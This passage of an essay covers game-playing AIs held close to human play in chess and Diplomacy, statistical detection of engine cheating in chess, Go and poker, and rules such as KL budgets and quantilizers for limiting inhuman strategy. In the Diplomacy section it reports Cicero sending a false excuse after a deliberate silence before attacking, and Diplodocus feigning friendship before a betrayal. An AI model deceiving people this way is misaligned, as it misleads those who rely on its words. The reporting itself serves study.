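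Matilda's results above 3000 can't settle the question either. That band contains the best human players, not superhuman ones. Magnus Carlsen's account, for example, averaged 3121. The test positions came from only 105 people, ten of whom supplied 39%. All the games were fast and played online.

Some of the moves may also have come from engines. Between 76% and 98% of Carlson's raw data above 3000 came from declared bots or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. He removed these, but undetected engine users would remain, and Stockfish's evaluations would predict their moves very well. A few cheats can't explain the whole result, because Matilda improved on Maia-3 for 91% of the players. Carlson's test in Go is even more reassuring. Engine evaluations helped predict professionals' moves almost as much in 2014 and 2015, before superhuman Go programs existed, as in 2025. The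 effect was only about 2%, so the test supports the idea that experts' own calculation brings them closer to engines, but it doesn't confirm the size of the gain in chess.

No person plays at superhuman strength, so even with more data there would be no human games at that level to compare a program with. Researchers can still ask whether a strong person might play each move. Even players rated above 3000 chose one of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves 99.7% of the time. A program that always picked the best of the five or six most likely moves would probably beat everyone. Hardly any of its individual moves would look strange, but the almost complete absence of mistakes would.

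## Diplomacy: an agent held close to human play that still surprised experts

In early 2022 Meta entered its program Diplodocus in a tournament of the board game Diplomacy, and it finished with the highest rating. Diplomacy players need one another's help to win, so Meta had built the program around a model of human play. Three experts later reviewed games by four programs without knowing which was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the most human-like. Yet an expert who played against it remembers it following plans that experienced people would normally avoid.

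### Seven players and no binding promises

Diplomacy takes place in Europe around the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are *supply centres*. Seven players each run a country, such as Germany or Turkey, and start with three or four centres and the same number of armies and fleets. Capturing centres lets a player build more units, and a player who holds 18 wins. Many games end in a draw, and a common rule then gives a player with $C_i$ centres the score

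$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

The scores add up to 100%, so an equal share is 14.3%.

Each turn, all seven players write orders in secret and reveal them at once. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, so one unit can't dislodge another unless a third supports the attack. Players may support each other's units, but no rule makes them keep a promise. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help.

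In the standard game, players negotiate privately before each turn. In *no-press* Diplomacy, also known as gunboat, they can communicate only through their orders. For example, a player may support a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking, which changes nothing on the board but looks friendly. Fast reactions and accurate clicks don't help anyone write orders, so almost everything strange about a program's play is in the orders it chooses.

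An unusual plan is riskier in Diplomacy than in chess because it often fails unless other players read it as intended. AlphaGo's Move 37 in Go didn't need Lee Sedol's cooperation, but a support order in Diplomacy has to match the exact move it supports. Suppose two allies could attack either of two provinces, and people in this position choose the northern one nine times out of ten. A program that has only played with copies of itself may have settled on the southern one. Its attack would then succeed every time with a copy but only one time in ten with a person, and its training would not have revealed the problem.

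### Self-play programs among strangers

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. They first tried it on a two-player version, France against Austria, where an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average. DORA played 26 games against five top players, including the one ranked first, and scored 78% after a correction for luck.

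In tests of the seven-player game, one copy of a program played against six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, had learned from human games and looked one turn ahead.

| Single program | Six other players | Single program's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA, trained separately | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

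DORA scored less than an equal share among the human-like programs, but SearchBot did far worse among copies of DORA. Two versions of DORA, trained by the same method from different random starting points, each did badly among copies of the other. They were presumably about equally strong, so weak play can't easily explain this. More likely, each had learned conventions the other didn't share, like players in the Lemonade Stand game who each follow a different equilibrium.

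Starting from human play didn't solve the problem. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet on more than 150,000 human games, then improved it through self-play. Jacob and colleagues note that this self-play led to a breakdown in cooperation. A program in the 2021 study that also began with human games scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000. Jacob and colleagues found that even an early version of this kind of program predicted only 37.8% of the orders people gave, while DORA predicted 29.1%.

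Meta later entered a retrained DORA in its tournament with people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that DORA scored 13%, close to an equal share. So the method that had beaten top players one-on-one produced an average player when it needed allies. One expert reviewer thought DORA misjudged what people would do and didn't allow for vindictiveness. Another said it attacked too many neighbours at once without considering that they would turn against it. The reviewers also saw easily avoidable blunders, so mismatched conventions were probably not its only weakness.

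### piKL-hedge, step by step

Jacob and colleagues developed *piKL-hedge* to plan in games where everyone moves at once. It applies the penalty on unusual moves they also studied in chess and Go, but it must work out all the players' choices together, because the best orders for one player depend on the others' orders. An *action* here means all the orders a player gives in one turn.

1. An imitation policy proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
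2. The program draws one action for each player. A second network estimates the score that each player could expect from the resulting position.
3. For each player, the program works out how well the other candidate actions would have done against the actions it drew for everyone else. It keeps a running average $Q(a)$ for each action $a$.
4. It then updates each player's probabilities, favouring actions with high averages and actions that people often choose.
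5. It repeats the last three steps many times, averages the probabilities from all the rounds, and draws its own action from the result.

The probabilities in the fourth step come from

$$\pi_P(a) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{Q(a) + \lambda \ln \pi_H(a)}{\kappa + \lambda}\right),$$

where $\pi_H$ is the imitation policy, λ is the price of departing from it, and κ is a number that shrinks from round to round. A large κ keeps the probabilities from swinging too far while the averages still rest on few rounds. When κ is close to zero, this is the rule from chess and Go with $e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$ in place of $2^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, so λ is the price of about 1.44 bits instead of one.

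The researchers tested how well different versions predicted people's orders in 226 games, and how they scored against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, piKL-hedge predicted people about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than searches without a penalty and was about 6% better at predicting people. In this test, then, a small penalty for departing from human play did not weaken the program and may have strengthened it, probably because it could better predict what the other players would do.

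### Different prices for the program and its neighbours

Diplodocus draws a new λ for each player in each round of its planning, choosing 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 with equal probability. With a single λ for everyone, it would model the other players as departing from human habits as readily as it does. When it chooses its own action, it uses the lowest value, 0.0001. On the first turn of the game, it uses higher values, including 0.01 for itself, so that its openings are more varied and more like people's.

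In a made-up example, Germany can send its units north into Scandinavia or keep them at home, while France decides at the same time whether to attack. Going north gives Germany a score of 30% if France stays away and 5% if France attacks. Staying home gives it 20% either way. People playing Germany go north one time in 20. People playing France attack one time in five, although attacking would raise France's score by one percentage point.

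If France's λ is 0.1, that extra point multiplies the odds of an attack by $e^{0.01/0.1} \approx 1.11$, and France attacks about 22% of the time. Going north is then worth 24.6% on average, which beats staying home. If France's λ is 0.0001, the odds rise by a factor of $e^{100}$, so France practically always attacks and going north is worth only 5%. The table shows how often Germany goes north.

| | France's λ is 0.1 | France's λ is 0.0001 |
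|---|---|---|
| Germany's λ is 0.1 | 8% | 1% |
| Germany's λ is 0.0001 | Practically always | Practically never |

Germany reliably takes the gamble only when it chooses freely itself and assumes that France will act like a person.

Diplodocus would play more cautiously than that, because it mixes all four values of λ. It would put the chance of an attack at about 66% and stay home. The mixture gives some protection against relying too heavily on human mistakes. BRBot, which Meta built for comparison, had less protection because it had learned to play the best reply to the imitation policy.

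Diplodocus also used this kind of planning in its self-play training, which started from a model trained on about 46,000 online games. Meta trained two versions, Diplodocus-High with λ at 0.01 or 0.1 and Diplodocus-Low with λ at 0.0001 or 0.1. The names refer only to training, since both versions used the same settings in the tournament.

### The tournament

The tournament had 62 human participants and 200 games, each with six people and one program. Players knew that every game included a program, but not which country it was playing. They had five minutes per turn, and the organisers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion. Each program played 50 games. The ranks below cover the four programs and the 39 people who played at least five games.

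| Program | Average score | Standard error | Elo rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | −20 | 32 |

A person who averaged 25% over 13 games placed second. Two people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but one had played two games and the other only one. The contractor who ran the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned.

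Both versions of Diplodocus scored about three standard errors above an equal share, so they were clearly better than the average participant. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players. Its lead over BRBot could also be due to chance, though it outscored BRBot by a much wider margin in tests against other programs. In a comment on a post by the blogger Zvi, a Meta researcher quotes an expert who ranked Diplodocus among the five best gunboat players, if not the best.

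### What an expert remembers

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's later program Cicero, described Diplodocus's play in an account that Dharna and colleagues published in 2026.

Germany traditionally relies on armies, but Diplodocus often built mainly fleets early in the game. Fleets did little to defend Germany, so the plan depended on taking Scandinavia before France attacked from the west. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they thought a naval Germany was no threat to them.

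In one game as England, Diplodocus gave up its entire homeland, and with it the ability to build new units. It used its remaining units to push into areas that were easier to defend. Later it recaptured its homeland and finished in a very strong position.

In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players normally treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it, which he took as an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched "a crippling attack".

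This is one expert's recollection, published about four years after the tournament. Zijlstra presumably chose these games because they were memorable, and he doesn't say how often such things happened. There is some evidence from the time that the play was odd. Hood reports in *Zijlstra in Ridiculous Dip Game* that Zijlstra, commenting on his tournament games on YouTube, called one of them ridiculous, partly because of the program's play. The tournament games are public, so someone could count how often Diplodocus built a naval Germany and compare that with how often people do.

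The blind reviews provide more evidence, although Bakhtin and colleagues don't name the reviewers, so Zijlstra could have been one of them. Each reviewer received seven games by each program, and no two reviewers saw the same games. One called Diplodocus-Low "very weak" and complained that it abandoned its own position for "questionable adventures" that usually failed. Another called it very strong and said it made some plays you wouldn't expect from a person but that were better than a person's. The third called it exceptional, though sometimes too aggressive. All three may be right about the games they saw, since a risky style produces both bad losses and brilliant wins.

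Reviewers mentioned fewer adventurous moves by Diplodocus-High. One called it "practical" and "a boring human, but a human nonetheless". Its training had kept it closer to human play than Diplodocus-Low's, and the two versions scored almost the same in the tournament. This suggests that a designer could remove some of the strangeness without losing much strength. But the evidence is weak, because each reviewer saw few games and one of the three thought Diplodocus-Low was more human-like.

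### How strange plans got past the penalty

Nobody has published the probabilities that the human model gave to Diplodocus's orders in these games, so any explanation is an inference from the program's design. The simplest is that the penalty was tiny after the first turn. The penalty for always choosing an action that people choose once in 1,000 times is $\lambda \ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9λ. On the first turn, when Diplodocus's λ was 0.01, this is 6.9 percentage points of score, almost half an equal share. On later turns, when λ was 0.0001, it is 0.07 points, and even for a one-in-a-million action it would be only 0.14 points.

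A higher λ would still only penalize departures from human play, not forbid them. Jacob and colleagues proved that with enough rounds of planning, piKL-hedge's divergence from the human policy is at most the highest possible reward divided by λ. If that reward is 1, a λ of 0.1 allows a divergence of up to 14 bits in a single turn, slightly more than the surprisal of Move 37. A λ of 0.0001 allows more than 14,000 bits, which is effectively no limit.

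Most of Diplodocus's resemblance to human players probably came from other parts of its design. It considered at most 30 actions per turn, all proposed by a network first trained to imitate people. That network was then trained further on the play of simulated players with a high λ. The program's estimates of who was winning came from the same training, so they were based on the game continuing in a fairly human way.

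Strange plans can also develop from ordinary steps. Suppose a naval Germany takes four turns to build up, and people take the first step one time in eight and each later step half the time once they have started. No single step is remarkable, but only one human game in 64 would contain all four. With λ at 0.01, the penalty would be about 2.1 percentage points for the first step and about 0.7 for each later one, so the plan would still be worth following if each step improved Germany's prospects enough to outweigh its penalty. The human model also takes as input only the current position, the previous one and some recent orders. Once Germany has several fleets, the model predicts what people do with several fleets, however rarely they get into that position. AlphaStar could build its extra workers despite its own penalty in a similar way.

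Diplodocus may have attacked Zijlstra because its calculations changed, not because it had planned to deceive him, though the effect on the other player is the same as a betrayal. It looked one turn ahead and recalculated everything each turn. Supporting Austria may have given the best expected result while Zijlstra was well defended, and attacking him may have given the best once he wasn't. One reviewer noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reassess its alliances every turn, which undid much of its good work in signalling.

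### A different attitude to risk

Dharna and colleagues think these plans arise because programs and people treat risk differently. A program trained to maximise its average score will accept an occasional disaster if the average stays high enough, while people tend to give more weight to the worst outcome and keep a margin of safety. Dharna and colleagues see the same pattern in Libratus's enormous bets.

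Zijlstra's own reaction supports this reading. He now fights harder for safe areas such as Scandinavia when he is under attack, even at the expense of his home centres, and says this has worked quite well. Neither the rules nor the limits of human skill stop him from playing Diplodocus's full opening as Germany, but he still won't copy it. He suspects it would improve experienced players' average results, including his own, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. He says experienced players learn to wait and see who is friendly before they commit, which makes their results more consistent.

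The scoring rule also encourages gambling. Suppose the other six players split the remaining centres equally. A player with 6 centres then scores 22%, one with 10 scores 51%, and one with 2 scores 2%. A gamble with equal chances of 10 centres and 2 averages about 27%, which is better than keeping 6 for certain. A person may still want something other than the best average score in a tournament. One reviewer thought Diplodocus-Low's gambles were generally right for a single game but too aggressive for a tournament.

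Diplodocus's apparent boldness may also come partly from better knowledge of the odds. A person who builds a naval Germany has to guess how often France will attack, while Diplodocus had learned from tens of thousands of human games. If most French players do stay away, the plan is less risky than it looks. It may only work against strangers, though. Because the games were anonymous, players couldn't recognise the program and prepare for it, and a French player who had seen this opening before would have good reason to attack. In a group that plays together regularly, a player who attacks new allies would also soon find it harder to form alliances.

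### Cicero's honest messages and silences

Cicero played the standard game, which includes negotiation. Human data matters even more here, because training a program to negotiate only with copies of itself would not teach it to negotiate in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

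Cicero's planning system first chose its orders, and a language model then wrote messages that fitted them. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically harmful. As a result, Cicero's messages were generally honest about its planned moves.

Zijlstra, also an author of the Cicero paper, describes a side effect of the message filter. When Cicero was about to attack a player, the language model's candidate messages revealed the attack, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn, it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks the language model learned this from human games, where people often say it after a silence. The excuse was false, so not everything Cicero said was true, although it was honest about its plans. People often accepted the excuse, at least the first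 time.

People also go quiet before they attack, so a single silence would not have given Cicero away. But someone who compared its messages with its orders over many games might have learned to treat silence as a warning.

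## Anti-cheating systems: strategy as evidence that a player is not human

Organisers of chess, Go and poker events have to decide whether a player's legal moves came from a program. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) relies on a statistical method by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, the rank below grandmaster. His method tests whether a player's moves are too good for their rating, but doesn't directly test whether they are strange.

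### How Regan predicts a player's moves

A strong engine first evaluates every legal move. Regan then turns the evaluations into the probability that a player of a given rating would choose each one, as Regan explains in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (2024). If the best move has probability $p_1$, a move that is $\delta$ pawns worse has probability

$$p(\delta) = p_1^{\,\exp\left((\delta/s)^c\right)}.$$

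The numbers $s$ and $c$ describe the player's skill. A player with a low $s$ notices small differences between moves, and one with a high $c$ avoids large mistakes. Regan estimates both from games by people with similar ratings.

Suppose a position has three playable moves: the best one, one that is a tenth of a pawn worse, and one that is half a pawn worse. With the values Regan fitted to a 1979 tournament of leading grandmasters ($s = 0.041$ and $c = 0.385$), the probabilities that a player chooses each move are about 72%, 27% and 1%. Under the model, the expected number of matches with the engine in this position is 0.72, and the expected loss is about 0.03 pawns. Summing these figures over many positions gives the number of matches and the total loss to expect from an honest player.

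The *z-score* expresses the difference between the player's actual and expected results in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{expected}}{\sigma}.$$

According to Regan (2025), in *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, a player rated about 2100 is expected to match the engine Stockfish on about 50 moves in 100. The expected rate rises only from 39% for players rated 1400 to 61% for those rated 2800. Suppose a 2100-rated player matches Stockfish on 132 of 200 moves in a nine-game tournament. If each move were like a coin toss, the player would match 100 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} \approx 7.1$, for a z-score of about 4.5. Neighbouring moves aren't fully independent, so Regan lowers such scores by 10% to 15%, here to about 4. An honest player would score that high about once in 31,574 tournaments.

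This full analysis takes hours per game, so Regan first runs a quick screening test that compares the player with broad averages. The full test often clears players the screening test flagged, because the best moves in their positions were more obvious than usual. The case that brought Regan into the field began during the 2006 world championship match, when Veselin Topalov's manager accused Vladimir Kramnik of using an engine and published figures on how often Kramnik's moves matched the engine's. Regan told the Los Angeles Times, in *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human* (2022), that he mostly couldn't reproduce the allegations. ChessBase reports that many of the matching moves were forced, and that the match rate was quite normal without them.

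### How many innocent players a threshold catches

A score that is very unlikely for any one player can turn up often among thousands of players. The table assumes that everyone is honest and that their scores follow the bell curve. Regan estimates that notable events produce about 100,000 results a year, one for each player in each event.

| z-score of at least | Chance for one honest player | Expected among 5,000 | Expected among 100,000 |
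|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1 in 44 | 114 | 2,275 |
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 31 | 621 |
| 3.00 | 1 in 741 | 7 | 135 |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,574 | 0.16 | 3 |
| 4.25 | 1 in about 94,000 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 5.00 | 1 in about 3.5 million | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The chance that a flagged player cheated also depends on how common cheating is. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 online. Among 10,000 in-person players with one cheater, a threshold of 4 would flag about 0.3 innocent players and at most one cheater, so the odds of guilt are at most about 3 to 1. Among 10,000 online players with 100 cheaters, the odds could be as high as 300 to 1.

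These odds assume that every cheat scores at least 4. If only one in ten does, the online odds fall to about 30 to 1, so Regan's odds are best read as upper limits. He argues that sensitivity doesn't matter here, because a test that misses most cheats will also flag fewer innocent players. That can't be right if honest players' scores follow the bell curve, as he designed them to, because the threshold then fixes how many innocent players the test flags.

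### FIDE's thresholds

FIDE has approved only Regan's method, which combines three tests: how often the player chose the engine's first move, how often they chose any move the engine considered equally good, and how much value they lost on average. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set a threshold score of 4.25 for online chess and 5.00 for games in person. If there is other evidence of cheating, a score of 2.50 can support it. The thresholds were the same in the *AC Regulations 2022* (2022). The 2024 regulations took effect in November of that year, and FIDE still cited them in a disciplinary decision in July 2026.

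A score above the threshold creates a presumption of cheating, which the player has to rebut if FIDE brings a case. An honest player who has had an exceptionally good tournament may be unable to do this, so the threshold has to be high enough to make such cases very rare. With 100,000 results a year, an innocent player would reach 5.00 about once in 35 years. The same number of online results would produce about one score above 4.25 from an innocent player every year.

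FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating.

### Evidence beyond the moves

Online platforms also record clicks, switches between windows and the time spent on each move. If the moves give a score of $z_1$ and this other behaviour gives an independent score of $z_2$, Regan combines them with equal weight as

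$$z = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Two scores of 3.5, each below both thresholds, combine to 4.95. The formula would overstate the evidence if both scores had the same innocent cause, such as a player knowing the opening well enough to play it both quickly and accurately.

The time a player spends on each move is informative because people normally need longer for harder decisions. Regan found that in the 2024 Candidates tournaments, which select challengers for the world titles, moves played within five seconds matched a rating of well over 3000. Moves that took at least ten minutes matched a rating of only about 2200, presumably because players stopped to think when the right move was hard to find.

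Physical evidence can count for much more than a small rise in the z-score. Hardly any honest player carries a phone during a game, so the case against a player with a z-score of 2.5 is much stronger if an arbiter finds one on them. The evidence has to be relevant to cheating, though. Regan would give weight to a heavy sweater in hot weather, but not to green trainers, however unusual.

### Hans Niemann, online and in person

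On 4 September 2022, 19-year-old Hans Niemann beat the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day. Niemann admitted cheating online at 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating in person. Carlsen later said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Chess.com closed Niemann's account and published its findings in the 72-page *Hans Niemann Report* (2022).

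FIDE asked Regan to examine the Sinquefield Cup and 13 of Niemann's other in-person tournaments from the previous three years. The Chess.com article *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling* gives his results.

| | Chess.com | Regan |
|---|---|---|
| Online games | Likely cheated in more than 100 | Cheated in 32 to 55 |
| The game against Carlsen | Some suspicious aspects, no direct proof | No statistical evidence of cheating |
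| Other games in person | An unusually fast rise, no direct proof | No statistical evidence of cheating |

Chess.com and Regan agreed that Niemann had cheated online more than he had publicly admitted, and Time reports that Regan largely endorsed Chess.com's findings. Their totals probably differ partly because they counted differently. Chess.com listed 11 online events and private matches, and in ten of them it counted every game as likely cheated. The list adds up to 112 games. A count that included only games with strong evidence in the moves would be lower.

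Besides the moves, Chess.com had data on timing and browser behaviour, and it says Niemann confessed in a private call in 2020. It also employs grandmasters to judge how "human" or "computer" a move is. ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros* reports that FIDE's investigators found inconsistencies in Chess.com's report, so the higher total may also include mistakes.

Chess.com had no move times for in-person games, as Deseret News (2022) notes, so its suspicion rested largely on how fast Niemann had improved. *Niemann Has Likely Cheated In More Than 100 Online Chess Games* reports that he was the only one of 13 top-50 players under 25 to become a grandmaster as late as 17. This is weak evidence, because someone has to be the latest in any such group. The pandemic had also frozen young players' official ratings while they improved, so some of his rapid rise may have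 been his rating catching up with his strength. Regan instead tests whether the moves in each tournament were too good for the player's strength at the time.

Regan thinks Niemann's confession matters. In the Los Angeles Times interview, he compared Niemann to one of ten golfers picked in advance from a field of 5,000. Someone in the field may well hit a hole in one, but it would be a real coincidence if one of those ten did. Niemann plays about 25 events a year, so by luck alone he would reach 3.54, a one-in-5,000 score, in about one year out of 200.

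FIDE concluded in December 2023 that Niemann had not cheated in person. According to KEYT, it also found Carlsen's suspicion reasonable because of Niemann's confession and Chess.com's report. FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason. Niemann had sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for defamation, and they settled.

### A Go player cleared on appeal

In an online European team match in late 2017, the Italian Go player Carlo Metta beat Israel's Reem Ben David. The Israeli team protested, and the league manager ruled that Metta had used the Go program Leela. According to Uberdude (2018) in *Decision*, a Go forum discussion, the main evidence was that 98% of Metta's moves between moves 50 and 150 matched one of Leela's top three choices. In the in-person games that the organisers checked, 70% to 80% of his moves matched. Other players pointed to his rating history and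 his weaker results in person.

The appeals commission of the Pandanet Go European Team Championship reversed the verdict. In its *Decision on the Italian Appeal*, it accepted that the suspicion was understandable and that the manager had acted in good faith. But it found weaknesses in the analysis, ruled that nobody had proved cheating beyond a reasonable doubt, and recommended filming players in future online games.

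The strength of the evidence depended heavily on how often an honest player would match Leela. Metta played about 50 moves in that part of the game, so 98% means 49 matches. If an honest player matches 75% of the time, the chance of at least 49 matches is about 1 in 100,000. Uberdude found match rates of 80% and 88% in one of his own games and thought these made a better comparison, because the players were closer to Metta's level. At 88%, the chance is about 1 in 76. Uberdude also suggested comparing Metta with players who had studied with Leela, who might match it more often.

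Leela was then only about as strong as the leading Europeans Metta was facing, as Vazquez Nunez notes, so a good human move would often be one of its choices too. Another analysis in *Decision* looked at Metta's win over Andrey Kulkov, a former European champion. Metta matched Leela's first choice on 31 of 50 moves, while Kulkov matched it on 34. Counting matches with any of Leela's top three choices put Metta ahead, 43 to 40. One game proves little, but investigators can get different answers by changing what they count, so they should fix the rule before looking at the games.

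### Bluffing frequencies in online poker

Poker sites see every hand, so they could calculate a z-score for how often a player bluffs. In the earlier example, a program bluffs with one in three of its bets, while professionals bluff with one in five. In 225 such bets, professionals would average 45 bluffs, with a standard deviation of 6. The program would average 75, a z-score of 5.

That score shows only that the player doesn't bluff like the professionals in the comparison. A person who has studied near-equilibrium play with a solver might also bluff one time in three. Sites generally allow such study between sessions but forbid advice during a hand, so they can't use near-perfect frequencies alone to distinguish a cheat from someone who studied within the rules. The frequencies would be stronger evidence of cheating if a player kept to them in thousands of different situations, because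 people find that much harder. Sites can also look at how quickly an account acts and how long it plays without a break.

### When the expected level is wrong

Underrated players create a problem for Regan's method that grows with the number of games. If a player's true strength is 200 points above their rating, they will match the engine on about 3% more of their moves than expected. Over 200 moves, this raises their z-score by about 0.9 before Regan's adjustment, a small increase compared with ordinary luck. Over 300 online games, or about 7,500 moves, it raises the score by about 5.4. Even after the adjustment, an honest player who is underrated by this much would average well above FIDE's online threshold.

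Regan says that many unwarranted suspicions have arisen because young players' ratings lag behind their true strength. During the pandemic, he estimated how quickly these players were improving and added the missing points to their ratings, for instance 15 a month for most teenagers. He also checks whether large groups of players score too high, since they are unlikely to all be cheating.

Studying with engines can similarly distort the test's results. Players now memorise engine-checked openings, often for 15 moves or more. Regan removes known opening moves from the full analysis, but he can't remove the effect of what players have learned about the positions that follow. He trained the version of the model he described in 2022 on games from 2010 to 2019. If players of the same rating now choose the engine's move more often, honest players will tend to score above zero. As in Go, the games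 used for comparison have to be recent, but recent games are more likely to include undetected cheating.

Repeated testing also increases false alarms, because a player whom officials check after every round has more chances to cross a fixed threshold. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, propose a running score that starts at 1 and rises when the games look more like engine assistance. They design it so that an honest player's score doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$:

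$$P\left(\text{score ever reaches } \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha.$$

An official who flags players only when their score reaches 1,000 would flag at most one honest player in 1,000, no matter how often the official checked the scores.

Their test also uses the order of moves, which Regan's totals leave out. It checks for play that becomes more accurate just after positions become difficult, whereas people usually make more mistakes then. In simulations, it detected 98% of blatant assistance but almost no subtle assistance. The players were simulated too, so the results don't show how often the test would wrongly flag real people who concentrate best under pressure.

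### Original play and public accusations

A single original move is very unlikely to get a player flagged under Regan's method. In the 200-move example, a move that matches the engine's choice adds at most about 0.14 to the z-score, and one that doesn't match lowers it. A player like the AlphaGo of Move 37 would stand out for repeatedly choosing strong moves, not for one unusual move.

People who judge games by eye are more likely to notice unusual moves, and they can be good at it. Regan reports that in 2012 Garry Kasparov correctly distinguished five games by human masters from five by engines weakened to the same level. Someone who knew there were five of each and guessed would get them all right once in 252 attempts on average. So style contains evidence that a rating-based test leaves out, but a test of ten games can't show how often an expert would wrongly accuse an original player.

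Kramnik, who was the target of the 2006 accusation, later accused others. From 2023 he published statistics about named online players, including long streaks of good results, and called Chess.com's weekly Titled Tuesday event "Cheating Tuesdays". Long streaks are less surprising when a player has played many games. Someone who wins 90% of their games has only a 1.5% chance of winning the next 40, but should have about 15 streaks of at least 40 wins in 10,000 games.

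In *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), a FIDE disciplinary panel banned Kramnik for two years on 3 July 2026, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service to chess. The decision was open to appeal. Experts consulted by FIDE had found that the streaks of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the players Kramnik named, were consistent with normal play. Kramnik objected that he looked for streaks of playing above expectation, not just winning streaks. The panel accepted that the experts couldn't prove his method unreliable, because he hadn't fully disclosed it.

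All three members found Kramnik guilty of bullying. Two also found that he had made reckless accusations of cheating. The chairman disagreed because he thought that publishing statistics was not in itself an accusation. The majority held that even if Kramnik's figures had justified a private investigation, they did not justify accusing people in public. It found that at least one player had suffered panic attacks and withdrawn from competition.

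## How a limit on strategy could be written, and whether it should be

A rule against inhuman strategies has to specify which moves or games count as inhuman. Several formulas can do this, but strange play can get past each one in a different way.

Suppose a certain position comes up in every game, and the program would play a move there that people choose once in 10,000 times, the odds Google gave for a human playing AlphaGo's Move 37. Or suppose the program has to decide 20 times in a game whether to build another worker, and it would always build one, while people do so half the time. Each choice to build is ordinary, but if people decide independently each time, only about one human game in a million contains all 20.

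The table shows how often five rules would allow each of these.

| Rule | The rare move | All 20 workers |
|---|---|---|
| No move that people play less than once in 1,000 times | Never | Always |
| At most 1 bit of divergence per decision | 11% of games | Always |
| At most 13.3 bits of divergence per game | Always | 71% of games |
| Quantilizer at each decision, q = 0.01 | At most 1% of games | Always |
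| Quantilizer over whole games, q = 0.01 | At most 1% of games | At most 1 game in 10,000 |

### Floors and budgets

The simplest rule is a floor on probability. The program may play move $a$ in situation $s$ only if

$$\pi_H(a \mid s) \ge \varepsilon,$$

where $\pi_H$ is the model of human play. A floor puts no limit on how often the program plays a permitted move, so the worker habit passes. It also fails in positions with many reasonable moves. If a Go player has 325 equally attractive points, people choose each one 0.3% of the time, and a floor of 1% forbids them all. A designer can avoid this by comparing each move with the most popular one, for instance by permitting any move at least a hundredth as common.

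A budget limits the KL divergence from human play, either at each decision or over a whole game:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_P(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_H(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le b \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_P(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_H(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big] \le B.$$

With a limit of 1 bit per decision, the program can play the rare move 11% of the time, over a thousand times as often as people do. Each extra worker uses exactly 1 bit, so this limit also allows the whole habit of building them. A limit of 13.3 bits per game would rule out the full habit, which uses 20 bits, but it would allow the rare move in every game as long as the rest of the play is exactly human.

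As with AlphaStar's penalty, a single rare move has little effect on an average over many moves. Over 100 moves, a 13.3-bit move adds only 0.13 bits to the average.

### Choosing at random from the best human moves

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that limits how much more often than people a program may do anything. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her idea, the *quantilizer*. It ranks the available actions by expected result, keeps the best fraction $q$ of what people would do, and chooses from that fraction at random. If people choose action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

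$$Q(a) = \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

if it lies above the cut-off and never if it lies below. An action on the cut-off gets whatever probability remains. No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as common as it is among people.

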